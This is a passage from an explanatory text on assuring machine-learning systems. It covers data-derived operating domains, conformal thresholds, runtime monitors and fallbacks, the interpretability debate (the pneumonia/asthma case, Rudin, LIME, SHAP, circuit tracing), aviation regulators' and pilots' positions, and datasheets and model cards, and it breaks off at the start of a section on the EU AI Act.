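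Defining the operating domain as a convex polytope causes a further problem, because a convex region that contains two conditions also contains every condition on the straight line between them. A detector might work in daylight and under bright street lamps but fail at dusk before the lamps come on. A single polytope that covered both good conditions would also cover dusk. Engineers can divide the domain into several smaller ones, but only if they already know where the system fails.

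They often lack that knowledge. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on defining the two domains and keeping them traceable to each other.

### Deriving the domain from data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, construct the domain from recorded operating conditions that people have labelled as valid. Each retained record becomes an anchor point. A formula called a kernel then scores how close any other condition x is to the anchor xᵢ:

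αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ) ).

The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the kernel, meaning how far the anchor's influence extends along each parameter. This local affinity is 1 at the anchor itself, about 0.61 at a distance of one width and about 0.14 at two. The program combines the local affinities from all N anchors into a global affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

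The condition is inside the ODD if its global affinity reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, two anchors give local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the others contribute almost nothing. The global affinity is then about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, so the condition is inside the ODD, although neither anchor would have been enough alone.

Weak contributions also add up, so ten anchors that each give 0.2 produce a global affinity of 0.89. With fixed kernel widths, collecting more data would therefore gradually extend the domain into conditions that nobody had recorded. In one artificial domain ten units across, the largest overshoot past the true boundary grew from 1.0 to 3.4 units as the researchers added anchors. Tying the widths to the typical gap between neighbouring anchors reduced the overshoot to 0.1 units. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels. The program also merges near-identical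 records, because three copies of an anchor with a local affinity of 0.5 would otherwise give 0.875 without any new evidence.

The kernel method follows irregular shapes much better than a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on artificial domains with known boundaries, using 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5. They scored each method's overlap with the true domain, with 1 being a perfect match. For two separate discs, the kernel method scored 0.86 and the hull 0.49. For a banana-shaped domain, the scores were 0.78 and 0.34. For a ring, both scored about 0.9, although the hull's errors lay further from the true boundary.

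However, established statistical methods did at least as well. On all five domains, a Gaussian mixture model, a standard way to estimate where data are dense, was also slightly better than the kernel method at ranking conditions by how likely they were to belong to the domain. The better reason to use kernels is that the same inputs give the same boundary, whatever order the records arrive in, and an assessor can recalculate it.

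A more basic limitation is that the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If drivers routinely go too fast in fog and nobody labels those records as invalid, the method will include fast driving in fog in the domain. Christensen and colleagues accept this and offer the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, to support experts' judgement. EASA likewise wants experts to review an ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies.

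### Setting the threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, the researchers' five-parameter domain included 86% of the conditions that lay outside the true boundary. They therefore set the threshold by split-conformal calibration on valid samples they had not used to build the domain.

Suppose the team has 99 such samples and is willing to exclude 5% of valid conditions by mistake. The program calculates the affinity of each sample, sorts the results and takes the fifth-lowest as the threshold. Now imagine adding one new valid sample from the same source. It is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five. The probability of a false exclusion is therefore at most 5%. With n samples and a budget of ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest affinity, where

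k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. Since k must be at least 1, a 1% budget requires at least 99 samples. In tests on three artificial domains, a 5% budget produced false exclusion rates between 4.9% and 5.2%.

This guarantee limits only false alarms. The calculation includes no unsafe conditions, so it cannot show how many of them the threshold will catch. A monitor that ignored its input and rejected 5% of conditions at random would satisfy the same guarantee and miss 95% of the unsafe ones. In the artificial tests, the calibrated thresholds excluded at least 94% of the conditions outside the domain, but those tests used particular shapes, and other domains could give very different results.

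The guarantee also applies only to samples from the same source, as the researchers' aviation results illustrate. They studied two collision-avoidance functions, one that advises climbing or descending and one that advises turning. Developers want to use neural networks for these functions because the conventional version needs more memory than current aircraft computers have. Because the permitted ranges were already known, the researchers could compare them with domains derived from recorded states, 622,110 for the vertical function and 385,925 for the horizontal one.

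With a 10% false-alarm budget, over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were within the permitted ranges. But it wrongly rejected 41% of valid conditions for the vertical function and 54% for the horizontal one. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because many of the test conditions came from parts of the permitted ranges that the recorded states didn't cover. An airline whose flights differed from the recorded ones could expect many more false alarms than the budget allows.

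To test how well the method excluded a dangerous region, Christensen and colleagues removed from the vertical function's data all states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. A convex hull around the remaining data still accepted 55% of new conditions from that region, whereas the kernel method accepted 4.2%. They then supplied 62,192 records from the region as examples of invalid conditions. The program repeatedly narrowed the most influential kernels until every example scored below a set limit, which reduced the acceptance rate to 0.55%. However, few teams will have thousands of records of the conditions they most need to exclude. Because the correction relies on the examples supplied, the defined operating conditions may still include dangerous regions for which there are no examples.

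### Detecting departures during use

A written operating limit reduces risk only if the system can detect when it has crossed it. EASA asks for runtime monitors that check whether inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), whether outputs are within their expected performance limits, and whether the component's confidence in its output is high enough. Part of the input check requires a record over time. A single night image may be acceptable, but if night images make up 30% of a month's images instead of 2%, the distribution has shifted.

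The simplest monitor compares measured parameters, such as the time or the amount of rain, with their limits. It can check only the parameters that have been listed. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for a condition that satisfies every listed limit but would fall outside the operational design domain (ODD) if a missing parameter were added. For example, smoke from a roadside fire could be a novelty if the ODD covers only rain, light and speed.

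An out-of-distribution detector might catch the smoke because it examines the input itself. One common type compares the network's internal signals for a new image with its signals for the training images, and raises an alarm if they are far apart. Many such detectors are themselves learned. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

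A model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that looks ordinary. For example, the pneumonia classifier that relied on a hospital's metal token would have used the wrong evidence even on many familiar-looking scans.

Abstention addresses doubtful outputs more directly. The model declines to answer when its confidence is below a set level, and passes the case to a person or another system. Suppose an eye-disease model makes 50 errors on 1,000 photographs. If it refers the 200 least certain cases to a doctor, and those contain 40 of the errors, its error rate on the remaining 800 falls from 5% to 1.25%. Referring more cases would probably reduce the errors further, but would give the doctor more work.

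A model's confidence scores can flag its mistakes only if they are low when it is wrong. D'Amour and colleagues compared two eye-disease models whose scores were about equally reliable on images from familiar cameras, but differed in reliability on images from a new one. Confidence is therefore least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, so the system still needs a separate check on its operating conditions.

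A monitor's benefit depends mainly on how many bad inputs it catches. For the customer with 30% night images, a monitor meant to reject all of them might also wrongly reject 5% of day images.

| Night images caught | Share of all images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 18.5% | 8.2% |
| 95% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 33.5% | 1.0% |

A conformal guarantee of at most 5% false alarms would hold for all of the last three rows, so the customer would have to test the monitor on night images to find out which row applies.

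### Backup controllers and fallback

A system needs a fallback for when a monitor signals that it has left its operating limits. In SAE's scheme for driving automation, a person must be ready to take over at level 3, while a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without help. A car can often slow down and stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

The options EASA lists include monitoring the learned component's output in real time and, if necessary, switching control to a traditional backup system. Another is to let the user switch the function off when its errors become distracting. These measures can compensate for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but EASA does not accept them as a substitute for the safety assessment of the whole system. That assessment must also cover the backup, and may require it to be independent of the learned component,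 because fog could disable both if they relied on the same camera.

Engineers can use a conventional backup to limit the damage that an opaque learned component can do, because they can check the backup by established methods. This works only if a monitor activates the backup early enough to prevent an accident.

False alarms can delay a system's response to real problems. With a 5% false alarm rate, a camera running at ten frames a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. The designers might therefore make the system wait for five alarms in a row before it responds, which takes half a second. At 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres in that time, and needs another 16 metres to stop under firm braking. The monitor has to detect the problem at least 23 metres before the point of danger, and earlier still if the brakes respond slowly.

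The backup also has to be able to do the job. Nobody can write an equally good pedestrian detector by hand, so a conventional backup will have to do something cruder, such as braking for any large object the radar detects. The car will then stop more often than it needs to. Operating limits are much more worthwhile where a simple safe action exists and the system seldom has to use it.

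## The case for requiring models that people can understand

A model may be dangerously wrong about some patients even when a hospital uses it only under the conditions in which it was tested. Supporters of understandable models often begin with a case of this kind from the mid-1990s. Researchers in the United States were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients.

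*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the same study had tested a program that learned readable rules. One rule it learned was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

The rule that asthmatics had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The treatment was effective enough that they died less often than other patients. But the hospitals wanted the model to help decide whom to admit, and a model that rated asthmatics as low risk would have favoured sending them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

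An accuracy score could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Suppose that 5% of the asthmatics in the test set died, against 11% of the others. A model that correctly gave asthmatics a 5% risk would score better than one that gave them 20%, the risk they might face at home. A runtime monitor would not have revealed the problem either, because asthmatics were ordinary inputs. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the uncorrected model is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

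The researchers knew how to correct what the network had learned about asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, although it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

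Their caution was justified. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate readable model to pneumonia data from the study, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed these patterns because the rule-learning program had produced no rules for them.

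### Reading an additive model

The later model is a generalised additive model. It gives each patient a risk score,

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where β₀ is a baseline and each term fⱼ is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into points. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms that each depend on a pair of inputs, which a doctor can view as a coloured grid. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

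The table follows one patient whose other terms are all zero. The first three rows use values from the pneumonia model, and the asthma value is invented for illustration.

| Term | Points | Score so far | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.197 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 14% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.147 | 24% |

A doctor who reads the last row can see that asthma lowered the prediction and object. Setting the asthma term to zero returns the prediction to 30%, and changing the term to +0.30 gives 37%. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease could pick up part of the same pattern.

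The model was also accurate. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On 4,352 test patients, the additive model with pairs scored 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that combines many small decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. On the much larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model practically tied with boosted trees at 0.78.

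That larger model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully. Doctors can instead sort the terms by their effect on one patient, and usually fewer than 100 matter for that patient. A bad term that affects only a few patients could easily go unnoticed this way. People checking the model also need to know what a sensible term looks like. The asthma term stood out because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. The pneumonia model's jump in risk at age 67 is harder to judge, because it could reflect retirement, a change of insurance or chance. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the terms as causes.

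### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of training an opaque model and explaining it with a second one. An explanation that matched the opaque model on every input could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a person reading it for one case cannot tell whether that case is in the other 10%.

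An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

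A simplified explanation cannot be completely faithful, as this argument shows, but it may still be useful. If a rough explanation had suggested that the 1990s network favoured asthmatics, the researchers would have had good reason to investigate. The objection matters more to a judge or defendant who has to rely on one explanation of one decision.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Where the data form a table of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. One of her examples predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

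- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. If clerks enter 1% of those factors wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. However, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and experts designed it without machine learning, so the comparison is weak evidence about complex learned models. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

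A program found the three rules by searching for the list that minimised

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Such searches can be extremely slow, though this one took under a minute. Interpretable models also require people who know the subject well enough to choose meaningful inputs. Rudin considers this effort small compared with the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

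Rudin explains why accurate simple models exist by using the Rashomon set, meaning all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the data permit many such models, at least one is probably simple. Rudin sees this abundance as a chance to choose a model that people can check, whereas D'Amour and colleagues saw it as a danger, because developers could not tell which of 50 equally accurate classifiers would fail in unfamiliar conditions. Rudin's argument gives developers a reason to look for a simple model but does not guarantee that they will find one.

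Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This seems easy to justify, since developers would have to try interpretable models and buyers could see how much accuracy, if any, they gain from an opaque one.

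### Images, speech and language

The claim about accuracy is weakest where the inputs have no meaning on their own. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing, because a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the image. A single sample of recorded sound also means almost nothing, and a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. An age of 86, by contrast, means the same thing for every patient, so it makes sense to give it a fixed number of points.

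Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a known sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which researchers built them. A person can see which parts matched, but the network learned in training what counts as similar, and that calculation remains opaque.

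A strict requirement for interpretability would probably amount to a ban on large language models, which have billions of parameters and no short list of meaningful inputs.

### Explaining single outputs with LIME and SHAP

Developers who keep an opaque model can use a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a second method produces after training. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one input. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for example by covering patches of an image or deleting words from a sentence. It runs the opaque model f on each copy z, and gives copies closer to the original a larger weight w(z). It then looks for a simple model g, usually a short weighted sum, that minimises

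Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

The weights in g are the explanation, and they apply only near the chosen input. For example, the age term in the pneumonia model is flat from 18 to 50 and rises by 0.35 points between 70 and 86. LIME should therefore show no effect of age for a patient of 40 and an increase of about 0.02 points per year for a patient of 78. If the altered copies covered all adult ages, the fitted line would fit neither patient well. The copies may also be out-of-distribution inputs, such as a street scene with grey squares, on which the model may behave unusually.

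SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death when it knows nothing about a patient, 14% when it knows only the patient's age, 20% when it knows only about a fever, and 40% when it knows both. If age comes first, it adds 4 points and the fever adds 26. If the fever comes first, it adds 10 and age adds 20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

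age = ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12 points,

fever = ½ × 26 + ½ × 10 = 18 points.

Together, the values account for the whole increase from 10% to 40%. The pneumonia model's 46 inputs give about 70 trillion combinations to consider, so programs usually approximate the values or use shortcuts that depend on the structure of a particular kind of model. Programs also need a rule for handling an input that is left out of a combination. A common choice is to fill it in from other patients' records, but this can produce combinations that no real patient could have, and different choices can give an input different credit.

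For images, developers often use saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most affect an output but do not show how the network uses those areas. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

SHAP might well have exposed the asthma problem in the 1990s network by assigning asthma a negative contribution to the prediction for many patients. But experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help people find faults they do not already suspect.

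### Studying the inside of a network

LIME and standard SHAP explain a model's predictions using only its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the calculation inside the model. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is about the use of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety.

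A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. To find out whether a driving network registers rain, researchers could record its activations h on rainy and dry images, then train a simple classifier with the score w · h + b to tell the two kinds of image apart. If the classifier works on new images, the activations contain information about rain, but the network may not use it. Researchers can check by shifting the activations in the direction w and seeing whether the output changes.

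With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. To discover what a network represents without such a list, they look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable. Individual activations are often hard to label because each responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each set of activations as

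h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

with nearly all the amounts aₖ equal to zero. Researchers then label each pattern by examining the inputs on which its amount is largest.

A circuit is a set of features that work together to produce an output. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in language models. The method replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute and maps how the substitute's features influence one another. In a companion paper, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used Texas as an intermediate step in its original answer.

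They also reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute only approximates the original model, so Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations also applies here, though unlike LIME's, these explanations can be checked with experiments on the original model. Researchers have since begun to combine these techniques. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, uses circuit tracing to study how a model forms the information that a probe detects.

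### Who needs an explanation

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, about how an AI application produces its results. It describes two kinds: development and post-operational explainability is for people who build, approve or investigate a system, and operational explainability is for those who use it. The table applies this distinction to a system that recommends an airport when a flight has to divert.

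| Person | Kind of explainability | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Development and post-operational | Which inputs drive the recommendations, and where the model is biased or performs badly |
| Certifier | Development and post-operational | Evidence that links inputs to outputs and helps to rule out unintended behaviour |
| Pilot | Operational | A brief reason, such as weather or runway length, and the system's confidence, in time to decide |
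| Accident investigator | Development and post-operational | A recording of inputs, outputs and the pilot's interactions, in order |

A circuit diagram could help the developer but would be useless to a pilot with two minutes to choose an airport. EASA expects short explanations in urgent situations, with more detail on request. It sees no need for new explanations where AI leaves the pilot's work unchanged, as with an improved traffic display. It wants recording for investigators to start automatically, before or when the system begins operating. If the developer has kept the exact model, an investigator could rerun it on the recorded inputs and change them one at a time.

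EASA does not require interpretable models. It lists saliency maps and local approximations among the possible methods. In September 2026, EASA told a conference of aviation authorities that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which represent pilots, want a stricter rule. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, their joint paper of December 2025, describes "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decision-making nobody can understand or trace, as unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in safety systems, in air traffic control or in maintenance. Their main reason is that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, which engineers can examine after a failure. They add that pilots, who remain accountable for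 the outcome, need to understand the system well enough to challenge it and have enough authority to override it.

ECA and IFALPA also object to building trust in AI as an end in itself. They want pilots to trust each system only as far as its abilities justify, which requires knowing its limits. An AI system should offer options, show how it selected them and how confident it is, and leave the choice to the pilot. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's first rule proposal, ECA warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

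The pilots' argument is persuasive when a pilot has time to weigh the system's advice, because a pilot who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation has little basis for rejecting it. It is less persuasive for functions such as collision avoidance, where the pilot may have only seconds to respond and must rely on earlier testing. If ECA and IFALPA require people to understand a neural network's calculations as well as trace them, their rule would exclude most camera-based functions, including any that tests showed to be safer than the systems they replaced.

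## The case for documenting datasets and models

Researchers could explain why asthma lowered the predicted risk in the pneumonia data only because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. A company that acquired the same records years later might not have known this, and could have used them to build a tool for deciding admissions. Supporters of documentation want the people who make a dataset or model to record such facts in a standard form for later users.

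Machine-learning developers often depend on datasets and models that other people made, without knowing how they were made. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, argue that accidental misuse is more likely when developers are not experts in machine learning or in the field where they will apply it, and that easy access to ready-made datasets and models brings in more such developers. In several of the failures described earlier, somebody had the necessary information. The makers of the kidney-failure data could have counted the women in it, and the thermometer team knew that it had changed the readings. Passing on such facts takes little effort, and it helps even if nobody can interpret the model.

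Without documentation, users tend to discover a model's weaknesses through its mistakes. Gebru and colleagues cite a study of three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were as high as 33%.

### Datasheets

The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply one with every component, however simple, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues propose that every dataset also come with a datasheet, which would answer seven groups of questions. The table applies these questions to an invented example, a set of retinal photographs that a hospital group collected to train a model for detecting diabetic eye disease.

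| Group of questions | What the creators explain | Entry for the retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, and who paid | To train a model for hospital eye clinics; the hospital group paid |
| Composition | What the dataset contains, what is missing, and which groups of people appear in it | 60,000 photographs of adults, 97% from tabletop cameras and 3% from handheld ones |
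| Collection process | How and when they gathered the data, and whether people consented | Routine appointments at three clinics, 2019 to 2022, with patients' consent |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed, changed or labelled | Staff deleted the 9% of photographs that were too blurred to grade; two specialists graded the rest |
| Uses | Past and possible uses, and tasks to avoid | Unsuitable for settings where many photographs are blurred |
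| Distribution | Who may have the data, and on what terms | Other hospitals, under a research licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how users learn of changes | A named data manager, who emails corrections to users |

Suppose a charity wants to use these photographs to build a screening tool for care homes, where its nurses would carry handheld cameras. Many residents have cataracts, which blur the picture. The charity would learn from the composition entry that the data contains few handheld photographs, and from the cleaning entry that it contains no badly blurred ones. The cleaning entry is especially valuable because an ordinary test would not reveal that gap. The clinic staff deleted blurred photographs before anyone divided the data into training and test sets, so a model could score very well without ever having processed one.

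Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before they collect any data. If the clinic staff had done this, they might have kept the blurred photographs and labelled them "unreadable", which would have made the dataset more useful. The researchers do not want software to fill in datasheets automatically, because much of the benefit comes from making creators think about their choices. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Product teams at two large technology companies tried an early version and tended to skip the legal and ethical questions, which had their own section, so the researchers moved these questions into the sections on each stage of the work.

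A datasheet does not prove that its contents are true, and dataset creators cannot foresee every use. They may also lack the facts they need. People who assemble a dataset from websites often cannot find out who appears in it, and the pneumonia records would have come with a warning about asthma only if somebody had already noticed the pattern. Writing a datasheet takes time, and a frank one may expose a company to legal claims.

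Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, cover language datasets and record details about the people who produced and labelled the text, such as their native language. FactSheets, from IBM, document a whole AI service, which may combine several models. *Data Cards* (2022) provides a template with separate fields for known suitable and unsuitable uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet.

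### Model cards and error rates by subgroup

A datasheet describes what went into a model, but a buyer also needs to know how well the finished model works and for whom. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- to two-page record to accompany each released model. Above all, they want developers to report error rates separately for different groups of people, types of equipment and surroundings.

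Suppose the hospital group tests its model on 1,000 photographs of diseased eyes and counts the cases it misses.

| Patient's age | Tabletop camera | Handheld camera | Both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 15 of 500 (3%) | 6 of 150 (4%) | 21 of 650 (3.2%) |
| 60 or over | 12 of 300 (4%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 32 of 350 (9.1%) |
| All ages | 27 of 800 (3.4%) | 26 of 200 (13%) | 53 of 1,000 (5.3%) |

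The 40% rate is not apparent from the overall figure of 5.3% because the worst group makes up only a twentieth of the cases. Night errors were hard to see in the earlier detector's average for the same reason. Reporting by age alone or by camera alone would also understate the problem, giving rates of 9.1% and 13%. Nearly all the charity's patients would be older people photographed with a handheld camera, so it should expect to miss about 40 cases in every 100.

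Mitchell and colleagues use "intersectional", a term from legal scholarship, to describe results for a combination of characteristics. They recount a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of hiring discrimination. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

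A finer breakdown leaves less data for each group. With only 50 cases, the true miss rate for older patients with handheld photographs could plausibly be from 28% to 54%, though even 28% would rule out the charity's plan. Five characteristics with two values each would split the 1,000 cases into 32 groups of about 31. Even if the model missed nobody in one of these groups, its true miss rate there could be as high as 9%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals as well as rates.

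They also want developers to report several kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of diseased eyes that the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy eyes that it flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged eyes that are healthy, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose the first two rates are both 5%. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 95 diseased and 45 healthy patients in every 1,000, for a false discovery rate of 32%. In a population where only 2% have it, the model flags 19 diseased and 49 healthy patients in every 1,000, for a rate of 72%. A buyer who planned to use the model in the second population but had seen only the clinic's false discovery rate would badly underestimate the share of referrals that would be unnecessary.

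A card for this model might read as follows.

| Section | What the developers report | Entry for the eye-disease model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version and what type | Hospital group, 2025, version 2, neural network |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Helping specialists at hospital eye clinics decide whom to see first; not for use without a specialist |
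| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age and camera tested; ethnicity not tested, because the clinics did not record it |
| Metrics | Which errors they measured, and why | Missed cases first, because they can cost patients their sight |
| Evaluation data | What they tested it on, and why | 1,000 photographs of diseased eyes and 4,000 of healthy ones, with extra handheld photographs as a harder test |
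| Training data | The same for training, as far as they can disclose it | See the datasheet |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and combination of factors | 5.3% of cases missed overall; 40% for handheld photographs of patients aged 60 or over |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | Patients may skip later check-ups after a false all-clear |
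| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in testing and advice to users | Not tested on badly blurred photographs |

In this example, the developers did not think of care homes when they listed out-of-scope uses, so the charity would learn of the danger from the quantitative analyses instead. A breakdown of errors can protect users whose plans the developers did not anticipate, provided the developers tested the relevant combination.

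A statement of intended use helps most when the labels do not mean what a user might assume. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample model card for a program that detects smiles, and ruled out using it to detect emotions. The people who labelled its photographs judged how faces looked and had no information about how anyone felt.

One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Developers therefore need a new card for each version, even if they have only retrained the model on the same data.

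Engineers can turn some of these entries into requirements. For the eye-disease model, one might be: "If a photograph comes from a handheld camera, the system shall refer the patient to a specialist." In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) looked for material that could become requirements in ten model cards and ten datasheets, containing over 1,200 sentences. They found a significant amount, along with repetition and uneven detail. They had sought out good examples, so ordinary documents probably offer less.

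Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they doubt that a standard format could prevent misleading cards any time soon. They recommend using cards alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

### Evaluation records, bills of materials and NIST's draft

The figure of 40% in the example depends on how the hospital group ran its test. A reader of the card might want to know who decided which eyes were diseased, or whether photographs of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate record for the evaluation. Its 27 questions cover who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how far people can trust the result. The researchers, who work at Meta, have published templates and filled them in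 for ImageNet and two tests of language models.

Two similar proposals appeared within about eight months. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines written reports with logs of individual test runs and information about the benchmarks, and presents them differently to different readers. These are research proposals, and their overlap suggests that the field has not yet settled on a format.

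An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, including its models and datasets. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find every product that contains a faulty piece of code. If the hospital group discovered that one of its clinics had mislabelled its photographs, a buyer with such lists could quickly find every system that depended on those photographs. Two established formats support AI bills of materials. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023 and has a place for the contents of a model card. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI models and datasets in April 2024. Software can check that a field such as "known bias" is filled in, but not whether the answer is honest or useful.

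To help make these formats more consistent, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an extended outline in 2025 for a standard on documenting datasets and models, and invited comments. The outline is part of NIST's "zero drafts" pilot project, in which it prepares early texts with public input and then passes them to standards organisations. Those organisations would still have to agree on a final version, and companies could choose whether to follow it.

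### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU has made some documentation compulsory. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law of that name, gives opacity as one reason for it, because people may struggle to tell whether an opaque system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit, as well as safety components of products such as surgical robots. (General-purpose models come under separate rules.)

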